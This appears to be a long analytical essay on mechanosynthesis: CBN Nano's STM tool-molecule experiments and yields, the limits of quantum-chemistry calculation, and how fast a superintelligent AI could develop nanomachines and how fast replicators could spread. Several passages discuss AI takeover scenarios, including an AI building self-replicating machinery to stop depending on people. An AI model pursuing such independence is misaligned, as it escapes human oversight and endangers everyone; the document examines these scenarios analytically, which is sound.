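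The scarcity of papers on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013 was a poor measure of how much research was happening, because one company had continued the work and was filing patents instead of publishing. Damian Allis, one of its scientists, says so in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post announcing the company's first paper on its tool molecules. In 2023 titotal, who found few publications after 2013, had judged the research "fairly dead".

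### A microscope turned round

The company is CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought its predecessor in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, and the Canadian government has partly funded the research. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's main papers.

CBN's method deals with a weakness of ordinary STMs. The same sharp metal tip images the surface and carries out the reaction, but the experimenter rarely knows how the last few atoms at its end are arranged. That arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something, so a reaction that works once may not work again.

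Eduardo Barrera and colleagues describe CBN's remedy in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (December 2025). They swapped the two sides of the microscope. The sharp objects are now identical molecules standing on a flat piece of silicon, and the moving probe above them is blunt. The probe is a silicon chip with a pyramid about 200 micrometres tall, and the researchers build on the pyramid's tip. Heating the chip at 1,200 °C for five minutes rounds off the point and leaves a clean terrace tens of nanometres wide, with its atoms in regular rows. The researchers can restore the terrace at least a dozen times by reheating the chip. Their earlier method, which prepared silicon probes inside the microscope, took between a few hours and a month.

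As the chip passes over the molecules, each one images the terrace above it, so the researchers can see the atoms they are about to change. They can move the chip a short way to look at the same spot with a different molecule, or to use that molecule for the next reaction.

The body of each tool molecule is adamantane, the ten-carbon piece of diamond, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three short legs bond it to the silicon below. Two carbon atoms stand in a line on top of the germanium, capped by an iodine atom. Without the cap, the outer carbon would react with almost anything it touched. The researchers warm the substance gently in a vacuum so that its vapour settles on the silicon. Some molecules land badly, but those do not produce a good image, so the researchers can avoid them.

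The hydrogen experiments took place in an extremely good vacuum at about 4 K (−269 °C). To remove one hydrogen atom from a hydrogen-covered chip, Barrera and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They imaged a few nanometres of the chip with a capped molecule and chose a hydrogen atom.
2. They raised the voltage until the iodine came off. At that moment, the image jumped in height and lost detail. Ultraviolet light, which chemists already knew could break carbon–iodine bonds, had the same effect on other molecules.
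3. They lined up the exposed carbon with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero, so that no current flowed.
4. They brought the two sides 0.2 nanometres closer, pulled them apart and scanned again. If nothing had changed, they went 0.05 nanometres deeper and repeated the check.
5. When the image changed, they moved the chip to a fresh capped molecule and used it to inspect the result.

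Lyding's group had already removed hydrogen with a current in the 1990s, so the voltage had to be zero to show that motion removes it in the new method. Barrera and colleagues calculated that a hydrogen atom loses about 320 zeptojoules of energy when it moves from the silicon to the carbon. But if the two sides are a little too far apart, the atom first has to cross a barrier of about 190 zeptojoules. That is more than 3,000 times the thermal energy at this temperature, so heat would practically never carry the atom across. Bringing the sides together shrinks the barrier until it disappears. Hydrogen is so light that it probably crosses slightly before then, by quantum tunnelling.

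### Hitting the right hydrogen atom

The researchers removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In the remaining trial the tool broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped a large patch of the chip.

That figure measures how reliably the reaction worked, whether or not the researchers removed the intended atom. They removed the intended atom in 20 of the 28 trials and a different one in seven. They then tried 24 times to remove a second atom, across the trough between two rows of silicon. Each attempt removed a single atom, and 21 removed the intended one. Over both steps, they removed the intended atom in 41 of 52 attempts, or about four in five.

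These were early tests, and some of the misses can be repaired. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves a silicon atom with an unused bond, called a dangling bond. It can hop between the two atoms of a dimer, and the researchers showed that they could deliberately move it back while scanning. Still, the trials are stronger evidence that the chemistry works than that placement is accurate to the exact atom.

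### Adding carbon two atoms at a time

Building also requires adding material. In May 2026, Megan Cowie and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that the same kind of tool could leave its two carbon atoms on the chip.

They first used voltage pulses to make two dangling bonds, one on each side of a trough. Then they uncapped a tool, set the voltage to zero and brought its outer carbon up to a point midway between them. In their simulation, this carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms. When the chip pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The freed carbon pair then tips over and bonds to the silicon atom on the far side, so that it spans the trough.

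Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, using a new molecule for each pair. Single pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K.

They also pressed fresh tools against carbon pairs that were already on the chip. The new carbons bonded to the old ones and formed a four-carbon chain across the trough, a structure that nobody had reported before. Four transfers made two such chains side by side. The researchers tried each step many times:

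| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four yields gives 70 per cent, so about seven builds in ten should finish without a mistake. Because the samples are small, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 85 per cent.

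Of the 351 attempts in the table, 24 failed. In nine of these, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of delivering its carbon, perhaps because the tool bent sideways or the aim was slightly off. Eleven other failures gave odd results that never recurred.

One wrong product recurred during the last step. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool sometimes bonded to the neighboring finished chain, or that the new chain bonded to it after leaving the tool. The lower yield in this step may be partly due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. But if crowding lowered the yield, the problem should get worse as a structure fills in, especially in solid diamond, where carbon atoms are packed most densely.

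### Checking what the tool had made

An STM image shows where electrons flow easily but does not identify the elements, so the researchers had to infer what they had made. The images of the carbon pairs match simulated ones, and a tool produces a recognisably different image after it has lost its carbon.

In July, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) added more evidence in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*. They tried to make the same carbon pairs without mechanosynthesis. They put acetylene, a gas whose molecules have two carbon atoms and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon and sent electrons into single molecules from a metal tip. In six cases, a molecule changed permanently into something that looked like a carbon pair without its hydrogens. Stronger pulses switched these features among three arrangements, which suggests that all three contain the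 same two carbon atoms.

Six is a small number, and these researchers also work for CBN. But the two methods start from different molecules and use different tips, so a mistake about the product is less likely than with one method alone.

### Changing one atom in the tool

The germanium tool is much less predictable on bare silicon, which has no hydrogen to limit where the carbon can bond. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. It often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. Because the results were so mixed, the researchers could not carry a planned pattern much beyond five steps.

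The difficulty comes in pulling the tool away after it has bonded to the chip. This strains several bonds, and the outcome depends on which one breaks. Calculations put the strengths of the germanium-carbon bond and the new carbon-silicon bond within about 1 per cent of each other. The silicon atom's bonds to the rest of the chip are each much weaker, but three of them hold it in place.

Blue and colleagues therefore replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which held the tool's two carbons about 5 per cent more strongly. They also shortened the legs so the molecule had fewer ways to stand. The new tool never left its carbon behind, and it removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

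Even a perfect record over 163 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. An attempt also counted as a success whenever the tool took silicon, even if it did not leave the intended surface. Sometimes a single approach removed one atom and knocked its partner loose onto the chip. The researchers spotted one of these stray atoms in an image and removed it with another tool, a simple form of error correction. In another sequence they removed about ten atoms to make an L shape.

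The silicon did not always keep the shape the researchers had cut. A dimer that had lost one atom switched between several shapes, even at 4 K. When the researchers removed atoms from dimers in neighbouring rows, the two remaining atoms bonded across the trough to form a new dimer. Jones had warned that surface atoms would rearrange like this when they lost their neighbours. The new dimers were stable and matched simulations, so a designer could perhaps allow for them, but every such change makes the next step harder to plan.

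### From four steps to a million

A yield above 90 per cent is good by most chemists' standards, but a machine that carries out many steps needs a much higher one. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. At 93 per cent a step, ten steps all succeed 48 per cent of the time, and a hundred all succeed 0.07 per cent of the time, or about once in 1,400 tries.

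To have even odds of completing a million steps, a builder would need an error rate of about (ln 2)/1,000,000 per step, or 7 in 10 million. That is 100,000 times lower than the 7 per cent failure rate for the first carbon pair. At two atoms a step, a million steps would supply only half the atoms in Drexler's arm.

These figures assume that nobody checks the work until the end. CBN's researchers image the site after every approach, so they can stop as soon as something goes wrong. If they could also undo every mistake and try again, a 93 per cent yield would mean an average of 1.075 attempts per step. A million steps would then need about 75,000 extra attempts, which would be inconvenient but not impossible. The remaining risk would be mistakes that the researchers missed or could not undo. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without one, they could miss or be unable to undo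 no more than about 1 in 100,000 of their mistakes.

Nobody has measured that share. CBN has shown that it can remove a stray silicon atom and move a misplaced dangling bond to the other side of a dimer. MacLean and colleagues suggest that voltage pulses might correct a carbon pair that lands in the wrong arrangement. If a tool removes a hydrogen atom by mistake, the operator has to replace it, and Cowie and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment that bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon mechanically. A carbon chain that has bonded to its neighbour would probably be much harder to fix.

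A builder could also make small blocks, as in Freitas and Merkle's factory, then test them and discard the bad ones. About half of ten-step blocks would come out right, which is wasteful but tolerable. But joining two blocks is a new reaction with its own error rate, and CBN has not yet reported picking up a finished block and bonding it to another.

### Conditions and speed

Each transfer uses up a tool molecule. The researchers then have to find another upright molecule, uncap it, line it up and scan after every small approach. At ten minutes a step, a million steps would take 19 years, whereas Drexler's arm was supposed to add a million atoms every second.

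Automation would help with the routine work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the United States, have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. The system moves whole molecules and, unlike CBN's tools, does not transfer atoms between them. An automated system would still do one step at a time, and a factory would need many tools working at once and a way to reload them.

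The cold also made aiming easier. Thermal displacement at 4 K is about a ninth of its room-temperature value, but at 77 K it is still about half, so the silicon result at 77 K is more encouraging for working at higher temperatures. Neither result shows whether an arm a few dozen nanometres wide could aim as accurately as a microscope.

There is also a chemical reason why diamond cannot yet be built this way. Each carbon atom in CBN's pairs and chains has only two neighbours, so the experiments have not formed the difficult fourth bond that bhauth pointed to.

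All the carbon and silicon results come from one company, CBN, which has filed patents on the work. Blue and colleagues state that their underlying data are not public, although academics can ask for them. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments yet. Doing so would require the tool molecules, the silicon chips and a suitable microscope.

The next experiments may extend the list of reactions. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary in a cryonics newsletter, says that CBN's conference abstracts describe work on carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms. A pair with a single hydrogen has two different ends, so the builder would have to control its orientation as well as its position.

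### What remains of the sticky fingers objection

Smalley had argued that a tool would often be unable to release its load in the right place, and that this was unavoidable. CBN's germanium tool put its carbon where the researchers wanted it in 327 of 351 attempts on prepared sites, while the tool with carbon in place of germanium never released its load. How strongly a tool sticks therefore depends on the tool and the site, and chemists can change both. No extra arms held the neighbouring atoms, whose own bonds usually kept them in place. Biostasis concludes that sticky and fat fingers "have proved to be design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these systems, and the yields support that.

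A single standing molecule is also sharp enough to answer part of Moriarty's complaint about blunt tips. But only one tool approaches the chip in each of CBN's reactions, so his objection to two tools meeting over one hydrogen atom remains unanswered.

Smalley's last objection has held up better. He doubted that more than a few reactions would work reliably, and so far CBN's tools can only remove hydrogen or silicon, bond a carbon pair to silicon, and bond a second carbon pair to the first. Each new reaction weakens his case, but nobody knows how many a machine would need to make its own parts.

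CBN's results establish that a machine can direct a covalent reaction by position, without a liquid or an enzyme. According to the biography of Allis on Somewhereville, they have resolved a feasibility debate more than three decades old. But that debate was also about machines made by such reactions, and CBN has not yet made a moving part. Jones's objections about friction and contamination concern moving machinery, so a stationary chain of four carbon atoms at 4 K cannot test them.

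## Whether nanomachines could be designed by calculation, without years of experiments

CBN reported its first carbon structures in May 2026, about nine years after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought its predecessor. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI goes from proteins to molecular nanotechnology in about a week. An AI could move that fast only if it could calculate most of what CBN's researchers had to learn from experiments at the microscope.

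titotal, who simulates materials at this scale for a living, doubts that it could. titotal thinks that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium is very probably possible, but expects slow laboratory work on the way to it even if a superintelligence does the thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they write that this sort of engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they expect the testing to be fairly short.

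Both sides accept that physicists know the laws that govern atoms and bonds, but they disagree about how much anyone can calculate from those laws and what else a designer would need to know.

### Why nobody solves the exact equation

The relevant law is the Schrödinger equation. Its solution, the wavefunction, gives a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. To store a rough wavefunction for one electron, a computer could divide the space into a grid with 10 points in each direction and record a number at each of the 1,000 points. Two electrons repel each other, so the likely position of one depends on where the other is. The computer then needs a number for every pair of points, a million in all. For *N* electrons it needs 10³ᴺ numbers.

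titotal works through the case of table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so even this coarse grid requires 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Adamantane, the ten-carbon cage on which CBN bases its tools, has 76 electrons and would require 10²²⁸. Chemists have better methods than a grid, but the cost of every known exact method still grows exponentially for molecules in general. Bigger computers hardly help. On this grid, a thousand times as much memory buys one more electron.

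### Trading accuracy for speed

Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method, represents electrons only by their density at each point. On the same grid, this takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density alone determines the lowest energy of the system. But nobody has a usable exact formula for the part of that energy that comes from the way electrons avoid one another. Physicists therefore use approximate formulas, called functionals, and the choice of functional limits the accuracy of the answer.

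The cost of an ordinary DFT calculation grows with the cube of the number of electrons. titotal compares it with a method called GW, whose cost grows with the fourth power. GW is much better at predicting a solid's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. Suppose that DFT takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine:

| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
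| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The simplest functional often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two. Even the full version of GW gets the band gap of diamond wrong by about 8 per cent. A tool designer cares more about reaction energies than band gaps, but faces the same kind of trade-off between accuracy and computing time.

At the DFT rate in the table, a calculation on Drexler's 4-million-atom arm would take about 8 billion years, assuming each atom had carbon's four outer electrons. But only a few dozen atoms take part in a reaction, so the whole arm doesn't need to be treated this way. The simulations in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* use DFT near the reaction and an approximation that needs much less computation for the surroundings. Chip designers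 similarly simulate one transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple component in a circuit of millions.

The head of a molecular nanotechnology company, arguing online that an AI would not succeed quickly, said that reliable predictions of these reactions need methods whose computing time grows with the seventh power of the system's size. Doubling the size then multiplies the time by 128. That is a fair description of coupled cluster, the standard high-accuracy method. The company head also said that helium was the largest thing anyone could simulate with it, but chemists routinely use it on molecules with a dozen or more atoms. Another of the claims was that DFT leaves out van der Waals forces. Simple functionals do handle these forces badly, but CBN's researchers used a functional with a correction for them.

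### Why reactions need better energies than shapes do

Density functional theory (DFT) predicts the shapes of molecules very well, even when its energies are somewhat wrong. A molecule settles into the shape with the lowest energy. Stretching or compressing a stiff bond raises the energy steeply, so a small error in the calculated energy hardly changes the length at which it is lowest. Suppose the error changes by 0.1 electronvolts (16 zeptojoules) as a carbon–carbon bond stretches by 0.1 nanometres. This acts like a false force of 0.16 nanonewtons. At a typical stiffness of 450 newtons per metre, the calculated bond length would be wrong by less than 0.0004 nanometres, or about a quarter of one per cent.

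The same error matters far more for a reaction, because its rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV changes the predicted rate by a factor of nearly 50. Even an error of about 0.04 eV, which chemists call "chemical accuracy", changes it about fivefold. Functionals also tend to be least accurate in the middle of a reaction, when bonds are half broken.

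The company head made the same distinction between parts and reactions. If gears and bearings are stiff enough and run slowly enough that no bonds break, then methods that treat bonds as springs are accurate enough to design them and need little computation, and AI could speed up that work a great deal. The difficult part is the chemistry that would make the parts.

But a designer can choose which reactions to use. By the earlier estimate, Drexler's reliability standard requires the wanted reaction to have a barrier below about 0.3 eV and every competing reaction to have one above about 1.3 eV. If every barrier meets its limit with 0.3 eV to spare, a DFT error of 0.1 or 0.2 eV won't change whether the design meets the standard. Calculation is much more useful for finding reactions with such wide margins than for predicting the result of an arbitrary reaction.

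### Two bonds too close to call

Researchers can compare predictions about CBN's carbon tool directly with experimental results. When they pull the bonded tool away from the silicon chip, the carbon stays on the chip if the tool's germanium–carbon bond breaks, and leaves with the tool if the new carbon–silicon bond breaks.

Blue and colleagues, working on bare silicon, calculated strengths of 5.213 eV for the tool's bond and 5.184 eV for the new carbon–silicon bond. Cowie and colleagues, working on hydrogen-covered silicon, calculated 5.200 and 5.139 eV. The differences are 0.03 and 0.06 eV, so a method with chemical accuracy could not reliably predict which bond would break. The two papers' figures for the carbon–silicon bond differ by 0.045 eV.

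Taken at face value, both calculations favour the wrong outcome. In both, the carbon's bond to the tool is slightly stronger than its bond to the surface, so the tool should have kept the carbon. But on hydrogen-covered silicon, the tool nearly always left the carbon behind.

| Competing outcomes | Calculated difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium tool keeps or leaves its carbon, hydrogen-covered silicon | 0.06 eV in favour of keeping | Left it as intended in 184 of 197 attempts |
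| Germanium tool keeps or leaves its carbon, bare silicon | 0.03 eV in favour of keeping | Left it in 107 of 197 attempts |
| All-carbon tool keeps or leaves its carbon, bare silicon | 0.30 eV in favour of keeping | Kept it in all 163 attempts |
| Four carbons form a chain across the trough or another shape | More than 2 eV in favour of the chain | Images match the chain |

Exact bond energies would not have predicted the result on bare silicon either. At 4 K, a difference of 0.03 eV is more than 80 times the thermal energy, so if bond strength alone decided the outcome, the same bond would have broken almost every time. The split was close to half and half, so something must have varied between attempts, such as the exact spot the tool touched or how its legs stood. Blue and colleagues found that the result depended on the site.

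The tool can also pull a silicon atom out of the chip, and this third possible outcome makes prediction harder still. Three bonds hold that atom, each with a strength between 2.18 and 2.59 eV. Breaking all three at once would take at least 6.5 eV, so the carbon bonds would break first. But if the three break one after another, each takes less than half the energy needed to break a carbon bond. To predict which happens, a simulation has to follow the atoms' whole path as the chip moves away, for every way the tool might be standing.

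Calculation was far more useful for the redesign. When Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon, the calculated strength of the tool's bond rose to 5.488 eV. This was 0.30 eV above the carbon–silicon bond, a margin more than seven times chemical accuracy. The researchers expected the new tool to favour removing silicon, and it did so every time. They also shortened the tool's legs in the redesign, so the trials do not show how much of the change came from the carbon atom.

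Cowie and colleagues also calculated a wide margin for the four-carbon chain, which had at least 2 eV less energy than the other arrangements they considered, and their simulated reaction led to it. They relied partly on simulated images to identify what they had made, so the experiment was not an independent test of the calculations.

Without experiments to correct them, simulations can give conflicting results. The diamond tool that had worked only about 20 per cent of the time in an early simulation worked every time in a more detailed one. titotal found the later result suspicious because the carbon always ended up in the higher-energy state. A commenter replied that the first study probably neglected vibrational energy, which can change which state is higher. Nobody has tried the tool on diamond, so the question is still open.

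### Whether thinking can replace testing

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect a short testing phase. They accept that fast thinking does not speed everything up equally. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours of travel on horseback, a car that goes ten times as fast only cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

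But they argue that a clever enough mind can also reduce the time spent on experiments. It might notice that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test. It might run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards. It might also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They also suggest engineering a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could run experiments without waiting for people to carry them out.

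Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Einstein's theory of general relativity, which astronomers first tested on new data in 1919 by measuring how the sun bends starlight. They say the wait for this test was eight years, which is right only if counted from Einstein's first prediction in 1911. That prediction was half the true value, and Einstein corrected it in 1915 by further thought, before anyone had measured the bending. The finished theory also explained an old puzzle about the orbit of Mercury. This supports their point that thinking can replace some testing. But general relativity has almost nothing to adjust, whereas a molecular machine depends on many particular facts about surfaces and tools.

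Their other main example, the Human Genome Project, is less helpful to them. Although it took thirteen years, it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years using better methods.

Another critic of the quick scenario, who regards AI alignment as extremely important, argues that the first self-replicating nanomachine cannot be a "one-shot" design. Engineers can often design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it, but there is no catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, engineers think much harder before launching a space probe than before changing a piece of software, because a failed probe costs so much more. But engineers also build probes largely from parts and materials they have tested on the ground.

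A commenter answered this critic with the example of a water pipe. Nobody can predict the swirls in the water, but the tap still works because the pipe confines them. Similarly, a designer of molecular machines could look for designs in which the unpredictable details do not matter. The critic agreed that engineers do this, but replied that they usually find such designs by experiment, as they did with reliable transistors. CBN's results support both positions. Covering the silicon with hydrogen, except at the two atoms meant to react, raised the yield from near 50 per cent to 93 per cent, but the calculated bond strengths did not predict such a large improvement.

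Yudkowsky replied to the critic by citing protein folding. In 2008 he thought it was the hardest step in his scenario, and claimed only that an AI could choose special proteins that fold in unusually predictable ways. AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of natural proteins in general, which is a harder task. He thinks the critic's reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold.

The reply is a good warning against treating a problem as hopeless because the general case is hard. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and no such archive exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI could produce some of the missing data by running coupled-cluster calculations on small groups of atoms, which it could not have done for whole proteins. Those calculations would still leave out how real tools behave on real surfaces.

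One commenter considered whether 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, could design molecular nanotechnology in a billion years. They could run effectively no interesting experiments and would have 10³⁰ computer operations in total, about 30,000 years' work for a leading supercomputer. The commenter guessed that they would have a 40 per cent chance of success. The head of the nanotechnology company answered "No, absolutely not", and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

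Neither answer came from a calculation, but the computing limit is less severe than it sounds. At a rough estimate, 10³⁰ operations would be enough for a few thousand trillion of the one-minute DFT calculations in titotal's example. The team could screen an enormous number of reactions to find ones with wide margins, but running more calculations would not make each one more accurate.

The comparison with fingers fits only part of the problem. The guesser knows nothing that determines the number of fingers, but the strength of a bond follows from an equation physicists already have, so a better method can find it without an experiment. titotal gives an example from materials science that is closer to the fingers, in which even someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly could not state the band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing its impurities, temperature and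 pressure. The Nottingham diamond project faced both kinds of unknown. Its researchers could in principle have calculated how a tip interacts with a diamond surface, but they could learn what was on the end of their own tip only by looking.

### What new AI tools change

In 2023 titotal expected machine learning to give the field modest help, such as somewhat more accurate results and a few extra papers. AI has since become much better at the calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98 per cent of the final answers right at an average cost of less than $3. Without web access, it got 92 per cent right.

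Four of the problems were in electronic structure theory, the field that includes DFT. At these rates, a million such problems would cost less than $3 million, while a million days of expert work would take one person about 4,000 years. So the shortage of people who can set up a calculation on a proposed tool no longer has to slow the research much, though large simulations would still need computer time.

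The test measured a narrower ability than designing a tool. Chandra and colleagues chose problems that known techniques could solve and whose answers they could check. They point out that a physicist first has to decide which questions matter and turn them into definite calculations, and that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. For a molecular tool, an agent could carry out a DFT calculation perfectly and still predict the wrong result if the functional is inaccurate or the real tool is positioned differently from the modeled one.

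Other AI tools deal with those two weaknesses more directly. A force field is a formula for the forces between atoms that leaves out the electrons, which makes it fast. Traditional ones mostly treat bonds as springs that never break. A machine-learned force field is trained to reproduce the results of many DFT calculations and can run thousands of times faster than DFT. In 2025 Meta and its partners released more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules as training data. With a good enough force field, a designer could simulate a tool approaching from thousands of slightly different positions. The mixed results on bare silicon make such simulations necessary.

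Such a force field reproduces the errors of the DFT calculations it was trained on, and it can be much less accurate in situations unlike its training data. A strained tool halfway through pulling an atom out of a crystal may be such a situation. It is encouraging, though, that even the sceptical company head described a force field trained on crystals that worked very well for liquids and gases.

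Machine learning can also improve the functional. In 2025, Microsoft researchers announced Skala, a functional they had trained on highly accurate calculations. It predicted, to within chemical accuracy, the energy needed to split small molecules into separate atoms. That result doesn't establish that it can predict barriers for reactions on a silicon or diamond surface as accurately. But if functionals become that accurate for surfaces too, designers will be able to trust the margins of more reactions, and fewer reactions will need a trial at the microscope.

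To build nanomachines by way of proteins, a designer needs to know what a protein does as well as how it folds. David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported in 2025 that it had used AI to design new enzymes that split esters, and had improved them over several rounds of design and laboratory testing. The first machine in Yudkowsky's scenario would need proteins that carry out chosen reactions. But splitting an ester in water is very different from adding carbon to diamond, and bhauth argues that enzymes are not suited to that at all.

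### How many rounds of experiment

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers make such debates more concrete by picking one technology, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating how long the AIs would take to develop it. For molecular machines, a crude estimate is the number of experiments that must be done in sequence multiplied by the time each one takes, assuming the AI's thinking takes no time.

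| Rounds in sequence | 3 days a round | 1 month a round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 83 years |

When Yudkowsky described his one-week route in 2008, some laboratories advertised delivery of made-to-order DNA in 72 hours, so a week leaves time for two rounds of orders. Automation has since shortened the wait for some products. In 2018 the biologist Dan Gibson described a machine that receives a DNA sequence by email and makes the DNA, or a protein or virus from it, in a day or two without human help.

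No such service exists for CBN's kind of experiment. Its chemists had to work out how to synthesise their family of tool molecules, and they need special silicon chips and a microscope near absolute zero. Robots could take over the routine steps, as the Oak Ridge system already does for moving molecules, but somebody would first have to build the laboratory. titotal thinks this would take more than a few years. Another commenter, who imagined a million superintelligences with a whole nation working for them, thought it might take less than a year. That commenter also gave them about an even chance of inventing some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years, but admitted to making up the number.

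An AI could also reduce the number of rounds by making several versions of a tool at once. If it had seen that the two bonds in CBN's first tool were too close to call, it could have ordered the germanium and carbon versions together and tested both in the same week. This works only for problems the AI can foresee. When a test turns up a problem nobody foresaw, such as a surface that no microscope can image, the next experiment has to wait for that result.

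The critic of a one-shot design expects these delays to last at least several more years, but not forever. Humanoid robots and factories that can switch products without retooling would let an AI do more of the laboratory work itself, and each published experiment on molecular tools leaves it less to discover.

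## How fast replicators could spread, and what a defender could detect

Once the first free-roaming replicator existed, however long the experiments had taken, the machines would do the building, and the pace would depend mainly on how fast they copied themselves and how much energy they could get. Physicists can estimate both. Drexler warned in a 1986 book that tough artificial "bacteria" might turn the living world to dust within days, a scenario known as grey goo. Freitas and Merkle trace the worry to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

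*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the most detailed calculation. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating the environment. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) raised several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them.

### What a replicator must do for itself

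A replicator operating outdoors has to gather materials, capture energy, make all its own parts and copy the instructions for making them. Freitas estimates that the smallest such machine, with two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, would have about 70 million atoms. The smallest cells that can live independently weigh about the same.

The materials a replicator consumes have to contain the right elements. Freitas compared some published designs for diamond-like parts with the make-up of living things and rocks. The designs were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2 per cent. A replicator built to those designs might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, because gathering enough sulphur would slow it down. A designer could use less sulphur, but any other scarce element in the design would also slow copying.

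Making the parts is harder than gathering the atoms. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, compares the task to designing a metabolism that turns raw food into another bacterium, with mechanical assembly added. A bacterium needs thousands of different chemical reactions to copy itself, and it still depends heavily on its surroundings.

The instructions are the easiest part of a replicator to leave out. In what Ralph Merkle calls a broadcast architecture, the machines receive their instructions from a transmitter and stop when the transmitter does. Freitas recommends such designs because they cannot replicate out of control, but they would be useless to anyone who wanted machines that kept going on their own.

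Robin Hanson doubts that small systems will become self-sufficient. In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed* (1996), he lists what a self-sufficient device would have to do: break down surrounding material into feedstock, plan how to build an object, retool itself, build with few errors, and repair itself or at least last long enough to make a replacement. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argues that futurists habitually forget how much each part of an economy depends on the rest. A factory in a box that could copy itself would have to replace a worldwide network of mines, plants and suppliers.

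Hanson estimated that manufacturing accounted for about 15 per cent of economic output, and the machines and buildings used in it for about 5 per cent. Control over atoms could directly make only the machines and buildings cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, the manufacturing box would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without human help, which required far better artificial intelligence than anyone had in 1999. The published debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson reprints Hanson's essay directly after Yudkowsky's post "Total Nano Domination".

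Hanson accepts that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, as algae show, but doubts that anyone would find it worth the cost. A company selling goods probably would not, because a factory that buys specialised parts will outperform one that makes everything itself. But an AI trying to stop depending on people might accept a much worse machine in exchange for independence. Such an AI would also supply the intelligence that Hanson thought was missing. His argument is still a reason to expect replicators to be slower than factories, since a machine that has to carry every tool it needs has more parts to copy.

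### A hundred doublings

If a population doubles in a time *T*, its mass after a time *t* is its starting mass multiplied by 2^(*t*/*T*). Freitas put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If the first machine weighed a picogram (a trillionth of a gram), about as much as a bacterium, the biosphere would be 5 × 10³⁰ times as heavy. The machines would match it after 102 doublings, since 2¹⁰² is about 5 × 10³⁰. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that living things contain about half as much carbon as Freitas had assumed, which would reduce the number of doublings by only one.

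| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 102 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | Freitas's minimum for a small replicator | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's estimate for a factory | 28 hours |
| 1 hour | Yudkowsky and Soares's figure for Drexler-style machines | 4 days |
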